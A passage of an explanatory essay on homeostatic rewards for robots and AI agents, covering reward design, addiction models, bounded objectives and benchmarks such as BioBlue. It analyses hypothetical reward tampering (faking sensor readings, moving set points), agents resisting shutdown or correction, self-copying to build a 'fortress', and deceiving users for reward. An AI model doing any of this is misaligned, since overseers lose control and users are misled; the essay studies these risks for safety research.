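| None, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

With the reward for eating, the bird usually got stuck waiting where there was no worm. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently, so it kept checking the other corridors.

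A better learner may not need this help. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The worm was never more than eight planning steps away, and once the bird could plan that far, the plain reward for eating worked perfectly. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. For birds with planning abilities between these extremes, a reward for novelty helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a different reward is useful only when the agent is limited in some way, and they note that allowing one makes design more complex.

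These results explain why a bodily reward might be a good design even when nobody cares about the body's state for its own sake. Thirst helped the agent in the same way that hunger for sugar may help an animal whose evolutionary success depends only on leaving descendants. The results also show how much computation it can take to find such a reward. Testing 3,240 candidates for one lifetime each would take 243 million steps, and Singh, Lewis and Barto averaged over many lifetimes to choose just four numbers.

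Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as the reward gains more parameters. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh instead adjust the reward gradually during the agent's life. But the designer still has to supply a fitness function, as with Eureka, along with a range of environments and a set of candidate rewards.

A designer could copy drives from animals and avoid the search. In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues suggest that genes leave much of behaviour unspecified and that an animal's sense of what is good or bad for it helps to fill in the rest. But evolution selected that sense for a particular body, learner and range of environments, and it includes more than homeostatic drives. Singh, Lewis and colleagues cite experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys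 pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A robot with only homeostatic drives would lack rewards that animals may need in order to learn.

### Getting work done for someone else

So far we have considered how much work it takes to specify an agent that looks after itself. The most serious objection to the outsourcing argument is that most people who buy a robot want it to do something for them. A robot whose reward depends only on its charge, coolant and motor temperatures gets no reward for washing the dishes. The dynamics of its body, however rich, contain no information about which jobs its owner wants done.

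A designer can respond by making the robot work for its energy, as an animal trainer does with food. Suppose a charging station supplies four units of charge each time the robot cleans a room, and the robot uses 24 units a day, including those it spends on cleaning. It will clean about six rooms a day and then have no reason to continue, because going above its set point would reduce its reward. An owner who wants twelve rooms a day has to cut the charge per room to two units. The owner therefore has to choose the amount of charge per room, and something has to check that each room is clean before the station supplies it. If a camera does the checking, the robot may learn to hide dirt from the camera, for example under the sofa, instead of removing it.

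The designer could instead give the robot a need that only the task can satisfy. Social robots already have needs of this kind. According to *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a common scheme turns each need $D_i$ into a motivation $M_i$ once it reaches an activation level $L_i$:

$$M_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D_i < L_i \\ D_i + w_i & \text{if } D_i \ge L_i, \end{cases}$$

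where $w_i$ allows for what is present around the robot. For a "need" for clean floors, $D_i$ would measure dirt. The designer would have to say what counts as dirt, how much of it should prompt the robot to act and how important it is compared with a low battery. That is a task reward, and calling it a need doesn't make it any shorter.

It may be simpler to keep the bodily reward and add an ordinary reward for the task. The designer then has to choose a weight between them. Here the bodily part does help, because it makes energy more valuable as the battery runs down. Suppose mopping a room uses one unit of charge in a single step, and the robot regains that unit 20 steps later. If the robot starts $x$ units below its set point and its drive is $x^2$, mopping is worthwhile when the task reward $\lambda$ satisfies

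$$\lambda > (2x + 1)(1 - \gamma^{20}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 1$, the robot mops first if it is less than about 2.2 units short of charge, and otherwise recharges first. The designer gets this rule from one weight without writing a threshold. But if the discount factor changes to 0.999, the same weight makes the robot mop first until it is nearly 25 units short. With a capacity of 10 units and a set point of 5, it would never recharge first.

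Engineers have the same problem with walking robots. *AI-driven quadruped robots* reports that they commonly add penalties for torque, power or battery drain while requiring the robot to keep up its speed and stability. If the penalties are too large, the robot walks more slowly or becomes less robust.

The last response is to make another's state part of the agent's own, as in the food-sharing experiments, where half of the partner's drive counted towards the agent's. With an owner in place of the partner, a robot would gain by keeping its owner fed and warm. The weight on the other's drive determines how much the robot gives up. If the robot is three units short of charge and a partner is four units short, the next unit is worth 5 to the robot and 7 to the partner. The robot counts only half of the partner's gain, or 3.5, so it keeps the unit.

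This arrangement requires a way to observe the other's internal state. The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* had partners built exactly like themselves, but a robot and its owner have very different bodies. The designer would therefore have to provide sensors or train a model to recognise the owner's needs. They would also have to choose the owner's set points, or learn them, and decide whose needs count when several people live in the house.

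Even a perfect reading of the owner's body would leave much of the reward unspecified. Clean windows and a correctly completed tax return have little immediate effect on anyone's temperature or blood sugar. To reward such tasks, the designer would again need demonstrations, comparisons or written rules to convey what the owner wants.

### When the total falls

A bodily reward reduces the total work most clearly when the body's dynamics already exist and the robot has sensors for them. A battery and a thermometer meet this condition, and so does a simulator already built for another purpose. It also helps if the set points come from facts about the machine, because set points that the designer has to keep adjusting until the behaviour looks right become another set of reward weights.

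The behaviour the designer wants must also largely serve those set points. Surviving alone for months meets this condition, as do a household robot's charging and cooling. Housework doesn't, so it needs its own specification whether or not the robot has a bodily reward.

Reuse can then spread the cost. Suppose setting up the bodily reward takes $B$ days, adapting it to each new environment takes $b$ days, and writing a reward over outside events takes $c$ days for each environment. If $c$ is larger than $b$, the bodily reward saves work once the number of environments $n$ satisfies

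$$n > \frac{B}{c - b}.$$

With the invented values $B = 10$, $b = 1$ and $c = 3$, for example, it saves work overall from the sixth environment onward. *Emergence of Implicit World Models* proposes homeostasis as a general, open-ended objective for autonomous agents, which would make $n$ very large. Researchers have published little that could be used to estimate the real values. A fair estimate would have to include the days spent building the body, finding its constants and discarding the versions that didn't work.

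## What goes wrong when the reward comes from the body?

A bodily reward depends on measurements, and a measurement can improve while the body gets worse. The earlier calculations assumed that the agent knows how much each action has changed its internal state. An animal usually has to learn from a meal before it knows how much the meal has changed its internal state, because digestion takes much longer than eating.

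### Rewards for an expected benefit

Keramati and Gutkin deal with this delay by separating the true effect of an outcome on the body, $K_t$, from the animal's estimate of that effect, $\hat{K}_t$, which comes mostly from taste and smell. The estimate determines the reward, while the true effect determines the next internal state:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + \hat{K}_t), \qquad H_{t+1} = H_t + K_t.$$

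This would explain why dopamine neurons, which are thought to signal errors in predicted reward, respond immediately to unexpected food. It also explains some rewards that don't match any need. Saccharin has no calories, but Keramati and Gutkin suggest that its taste leads animals to overestimate what it will do for them. Food injected into a vein has no taste, so the estimate and the reward are both zero.

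The proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable holds only if the agent's estimate of the level it will reach is unbiased. In the proof, the drive after one step is also the drive before the next, so the intermediate terms largely cancel. An agent with a wrong estimate is rewarded for a level it doesn't reach, and it can then collect the same reward again.

Suppose the two-store robot is 4 units short of charge, its drive is the square of the shortage, and its reward is calculated from the charge that a station signals it has delivered. A working station signals and delivers one unit per step, so the robot receives rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1. A faulty station signals one unit per step but delivers nothing, so the robot receives 7 on every step. If we ignore battery drain, the return at $\gamma = 0.9$ is about 14.7 at the working station and 70 at the faulty one. The robot would therefore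 maximize its return by staying at the faulty station until its battery ran out.

With a curved drive, even an unbiased estimate can cause a small error. If the announcements are one unit too high half the time and one unit too low the other half, the reward for each unit averages 1 less than it should. The last unit before the set point then earns nothing on average, so the robot has no reason to take it.

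Keramati and Gutkin tested their account against a 1969 experiment by McFarland. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for drinking water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water by mouth to one group and through a tube into the stomach to the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked more slowly as their thirst faded. The second group never switched, although the yellow key gave them the same amount of water. In the simulation, the estimate equalled the true amount for water by mouth and was zero for water by tube, and the simulated animals behaved like the real ones.

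Satiation, by contrast, depended on the total amount of water the animals received, whatever the proportion from each route. The model reproduces this because its internal state follows the water's true effect. It also predicts that animals will reach satiety sooner when more of the water comes by mouth, because each peck then seems more rewarding and they peck faster.

The estimate probably does not depend on taste alone. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin say that it can be innate or learned by correcting errors, and they cite a 2022 study by Grove and others in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. A reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's paper also pointed them to research by Beeler and colleagues, which found that taste without nutrition does not stay rewarding. An animal may therefore stop being fooled by taste after enough experience.

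A robot's designer can avoid the faulty-station problem by calculating the reward from successive battery readings, as most of the simulated agents did. Gauge errors then matter, but constant ones are less dangerous. A robot whose gauge always reads 2 units too high will keep its battery 2 units below the intended level, but it can't collect the same reward repeatedly, because each reward is calculated from the change since the previous reading.

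### Overeating and addiction

*eLife* initially rejected Keramati and Gutkin's paper. One editor had objected that obesity and drug-taking are clearly not homeostatic, and the journal asked in its decision letter whether this undermined the theory's basic assumptions. In the version *eLife* later published, Keramati and Gutkin added a simulation of overeating and presented it as a way the system they describe can go wrong.

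They assumed that very palatable food, rich in fat, sugar or salt, brings an extra reward $T$ that doesn't depend on need:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t) + T.$$

A simulated animal that started 50 units below its set point ate ordinary food until it reached the set point. When given palatable food with the same nutritional content, it ate more and settled above the set point. When both foods were available, it preferred the palatable one and again settled above it.

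If the drive is the squared deviation, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$ or underestimating the internal state by that amount, so the animal acts hungrier than it is. A designer could cause the same problem by adding a bonus meant to guide learning. For example, if the two-store robot gets a bonus of 4 for each unit of charge, it will keep its battery 2 units above the set point.

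This only partly answers the editors. Someone could add a similar term for almost any behaviour that conflicts with homeostasis, so the model's ability to produce overeating is weak evidence for it. The formula does make one more specific prediction, that for the same bonus, food with more nutritional content per portion should push the animal less far above its set point.

Explaining addiction required a different change to the theory. In 2014 Keramati and Gutkin suggested that set points might adapt to experience, and a 2017 paper by Keramati, Durand and others used this idea to model cocaine addiction. In their model, cocaine quickly corrects a deviation from the set point, but repeated use slowly raises the set point. According to Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, the model accounts for escalating drug use and for relapses that depend on the dose.

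A simplified example shows why a rising set point has these effects. Suppose the body clears a quarter of the drug present every hour. If the set point rises from 5 to 8, the amount needed to stay there rises from 1.25 to 2 units an hour. Going without the drug also becomes worse, because the drive at a level of zero rises from 25 to 64. The first unit after abstinence then brings a reward of 15 instead of 9. Each dose reduces the drive in the short term but increases it in the long term by raising the set point.

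Adaptive set points may still be useful in a robot, for example if its motors can safely run hotter in summer. But if experience can move the set points, the designer has to limit how far they move.

### Changing the reading instead of the body

In these examples the sensor readings are misleading by accident. An agent can also learn to produce misleading readings that increase its reward, which researchers call reward tampering. Suppose a robot earns reward for cooling its motors, and its temperature sensor is near the outer casing. Pressing the casing against a cold window lowers the reading while the motors stay hot. The robot can learn to do this by trial and error, without understanding the sensor.

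Textbooks place the reward outside the agent so that the agent can't set it at will. A bodily reward makes that boundary harder to maintain, because the robot always carries the sensors with it. If the owner gives rewards through a separate computer, the robot has to gain access to that computer or influence the owner to tamper with its reward. Casings, locked software and spare sensors can protect an internal signal, but they add work for the designer.

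However, drive reduction limits how much the agent can gain from a false reading. The return equals the current drive minus a weighted average of later drives, and drives can't be negative, so the return can't exceed the current drive. For a robot that is 4 units short, that limit is 16. Actually charging already gives about 14.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so freezing the gauge at the set point would add only 1.3. By contrast, a robot that controlled an external reward signal of up to 10 per step could get a return of 100, and more if the software accepted larger numbers.

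The limit does not apply if the robot can rewrite the formula or the constant that multiplies the drive. It also doesn't protect the robot's body. If the gauge is frozen at the set point, the measured drive stays at zero, so the robot has no reason to recharge and receives no penalty when it stops with an empty battery. An animal that fooled itself in this way would probably die early and leave few descendants, but a learning algorithm records a high return and makes the same behaviour more likely in the next robot.

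A robot could also tamper with its reward by moving the set point. If it sets its target to its current battery level, the drive falls to zero without any charging. Animals can also receive false signals further along the pathway. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that directly stimulating the brain's reward circuits, or taking drugs that act on dopamine receptors, can cause overeating long after the body has enough energy.

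A designer can look for tampering by comparing measurements that should agree. It is suspicious if a battery reads full after hours of work without charging, or if a motor reads cool while drawing a lot of current. These checks depend on knowing how the body should behave, so the designer needs the model of the battery and motors that a bodily reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Would a vulnerable machine care about consequences?

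Some researchers think a machine with its own needs could be safer than one without them. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose robots that regulate their own internal condition and have self-preservation as an overarching goal. They suggest that such machines might develop an equivalent of feelings, and so come to care about what they do. In a 2023 *Science Robotics* article, Christov-Moore and others, including Man and Damasio, argue that artificial agents need both vulnerability and empathy to keep them from harming people.

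Some evidence suggests that vulnerability can help a machine learn. *Need is All You Need* describes a neural network that classified handwritten digits, some of which raised or lowered its learning rate. The network used its classifications to regulate itself, so mistakes affected its ability to learn. When the labels assigned to the images kept changing, it adapted better than ordinary networks, especially when the changes were frequent. But the variable learning rate may account for much of this advantage, and a designer could vary the rate without giving the network anything like a need.

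Adapting to new labels is also very different from caring about other people. In the food-sharing experiments of *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, which Man co-wrote, the agents' own needs gave them a reason to look after themselves, but their concern for a partner had to come from the coupling term.

Critics of need-driven machines worry about their self-interest. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises the theoretical argument that capable agents may protect themselves whatever their final goal, because an agent that someone has switched off or modified can no longer pursue that goal. The robots that Man and Damasio propose would have self-preservation as a goal from the start, so they might resist being switched off even if they had no other task to finish.

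Whether the robot would resist being switched off depends on the reward formula. The table shows the return from staying on at $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with a return of 0 from being switched off. In the first case, the robot is at its set points and its drive is expected to average 4 from then on. In the second, it is next to a charger and 4 units short of its set points, where it can stay after recharging. The figures are calculated from the earlier formulas, not measured in an experiment.

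| Reward at each step | At its set points | 4 units short, next to a charger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every step it stays on | 100 | 100 |
| $-D$ | −400 | −13.9 |
| Reduction in $D$ | −4 | 15.9 |

A robot rewarded for staying on always gains by preventing shutdown. One with a reward of $-D$ gains by being switched off, which is a problem for an owner who needs it to work. One rewarded for drive reduction gains by preventing shutdown only when it has a need it can soon satisfy, so its owner could switch it off most easily after it had recharged.

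The designer can easily lose this advantage. Suppose they add a penalty of 20 to deter fatal accidents such as a fall down the stairs. If the penalty also applies to the off switch, staying on at the set points becomes better than being switched off by 16. The designer has to make the robot avoid accidents without making it avoid its owner, and a drive function doesn't distinguish between the two.

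Keramati and Gutkin note that, for animals, physiological stability is a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice it for their offspring. A robot rewarded only for keeping its own body stable would have no reason to damage itself to save a child.

### The case for a target that is enough

A separate safety argument concerns the shape of the reward and applies even to agents without a body. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that many dangers come from objectives with no upper limit. The standard thought experiment is an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible and uses up everything else in the process. Pihlakas would give the agent several targets and penalise deviations in both directions:

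$$r = -\sum_i w_i\,(\text{target}_i - \text{actual}_i)^2.$$

If the target is 100 paperclips, the hundredth paperclip raises the reward by 1 and the next one lowers it by 1. The penalty grows disproportionately with the distance from the target, so an agent with several such targets has little reason to neglect one while perfecting another. Once it has met all of them, it can stop acting. Pihlakas thinks this limits the damage a badly designed agent could do.

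He also argues that such an agent would be easier to correct, because it would expect its targets to change and would have little reason to plan far ahead. This doesn't follow from the formula alone. Suppose the robot is rewarded for reducing its drive and has a charge level of 5 when its owner raises the set point from 5 to 8. The drive jumps to 9, so the robot receives a reward of −9, then rewards of 5, 3 and 1 over the next three steps as it recharges. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the change gives it a discounted total of about −1.3, so it has a small incentive to stop the owner. The designer could remove the initial penalty by leaving the jump out of the reward, but the robot would then gain from having its set point changed repeatedly.

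A commenter on Pihlakas's article raised a more fundamental objection. An AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin can still try to become more certain that they will stay there, perhaps by building an impenetrable fortress around the bin. The target limits the number of paperclips, but the AI can always become a little more certain.

Suppose losing the paperclips would reduce the agent's reward by 100 units, and there is a 1 per cent chance of this happening. The expected loss is 1 unit. If each layer of protection halves the risk, the first layer saves 0.5 units, the second 0.25 and so on. If effort doesn't reduce its reward, the agent will keep adding layers forever, because each one still saves something. If the effort of adding each layer reduces its reward by 0.01 units, the agent will stop after six, because the seventh would save only about 0.008.

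The commenter's AI finds effort unpleasant, but it can avoid it by renting a server and running a copy of itself without the code that makes effort unpleasant. The original can then rest while the copy builds the fortress. Other objectives may not prevent this, since the original can pursue them while the copy works.

Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and said that bounded objectives are necessary but not sufficient for safety. He disputed the assumption that making the copy would have no downside for the original agent, because that agent should be responsible for what the copy does. He added that a properly designed copy would have several objectives and take account of the fortress's side effects. This reasonably describes how a safe copy should behave, but it doesn't explain why an AI trying to protect its paperclips would make one that was properly designed. Another commenter thought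 the approach suited agents of roughly human ability that couldn't make many copies.

The objection applies to bodily needs too. A battery has a maximum charge, but there is no natural limit on how many spare batteries or chargers a robot could collect in case one fails. Simulated homeostatic agents have learned to stock up when resources were sparse. Stockpiling is harmless and sensible in a small simulated world, but an agent with access to money and factories could take it much further.

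One response is to stop maximising. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes algorithms that aim to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target. If the target is 100 paperclips, an agent that will make 100 on average has met its goal and gains nothing from building a fortress. But an even chance of 0 or 200 paperclips also meets that goal, so a designer who objects to the gamble needs to specify an acceptable spread of outcomes as well.

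Pihlakas lists other difficulties with multiple targets. A target that is impossible to reach can take up all the agent's attention because it is always the furthest from being met, so the agent needs some way to give up on it. A safety target needs a limit too, or the agent might use all its resources checking that it has caused no harm.

### Testing whether AI systems know when to stop

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) presents a set of small grid worlds that test for some of these problems. Agents have to keep bodily variables within limits, balance several objectives and share resources. The tests are meant to reveal agents that consume too much of something they need, pursue one objective at the expense of the others or use up a shared resource.

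In the discussion of *Building AI safety benchmark environments*, a commenter objected that grid worlds present the things an agent should value as ready-made objects. An agent in the real world has to learn to recognise them from much messier information. The reply was that simulations do need to be complex enough, but that complexity also has disadvantages. Simple worlds are probably more useful for finding failures than for showing that an agent is safe, because an agent that overeats on a small grid clearly has a problem, while one that doesn't might still fail elsewhere.

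In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models similar tasks in a simplified text format. The models had to manage a renewable resource, keep one or more variables near their targets, or balance objectives with diminishing returns. They received explicit feedback on each objective over many steps.

The models usually understood the task and behaved sensibly at first. Later, they often began to ignore the targets and increase a variable without limit, or to concentrate on one objective and neglect the rest. Some fell into repetitive patterns and seemed to imitate their own earlier actions. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an earlier report on the experiments by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, found that models rarely recovered once these failures had started, although some runs succeeded to the end.

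Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models are less moderate than they appear and tend to drift towards maximising a single quantity. Another explanation, suggested by the repetitive patterns, is that a long record of similar actions leads a model to continue the pattern whatever the goal. Shortening the record might help if repetition is the cause, but it would do little to change a general tendency to maximise.

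The experiments also don't test the main claim about bounded rewards, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose described the targets to existing models but didn't train them with a homeostatic reward. The results show that describing a limit to a model may not be enough to keep it within that limit for long, but they don't show whether training with such a reward would work better. The first results appeared in March 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

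*Research agenda for training aligned AIs*, published in December 2025, proposes filling this gap with target ranges for bounded objectives and diminishing returns for the rest, both in reinforcement learning and in fine-tuning language models. An informative experiment would be to train otherwise identical models with and without these rewards, then test them on long tasks they hadn't seen.

### Rewards from signals in the world

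David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed more broadly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems should learn less from human data and judgements and more from the measured consequences of their own actions. They call these measurements grounded rewards, which could include heart rate, exam results, energy use or the carbon dioxide in the air.

Like homeostatic reinforcement learning, this approach relies on measurements of physical consequences, but the measurements need not come from the agent's own body, which makes it easier to reward work for other people. For a user who wants to get fitter, the system might combine heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine the signals, and that the user's feedback could correct the combination over time. They argue that people could therefore notice a badly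 chosen reward and change it before it caused serious harm.

A measured signal can still be a poor proxy. A drug that slows the heart lowers a person's resting heart rate without making them fitter, and a step counter attached to a dog records steps its owner didn't take. These examples have the same structure as the saccharin and cold-window examples, except that the signal is meant to measure the user's body instead of the agent's.

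The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), that a sufficiently capable agent trained this way would care about the signals and the user's approval, but not about the user. It could then get more reward by deceiving or pressuring the user than by helping. He also doubts that people could correct the reward later, because an agent that expected the correction to reduce its reward would have a reason to prevent it.

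The two sides disagree mainly about how capable the agent will be when its reward turns out to be wrong. Correcting the reward through feedback could plausibly work for a fitness app that can only send messages, since the user can ignore or delete the app. Correction through feedback is much less reliable for an agent that can copy itself, spend money and predict how its user will react.

Byrnes thinks people treat each other well partly because the brain's reward system includes social drives, and that researchers don't yet know how to write an equivalent for an AI. The coupling term in the food-sharing experiments is a very simple attempt at such an equivalent, for a partner whose only need was food.
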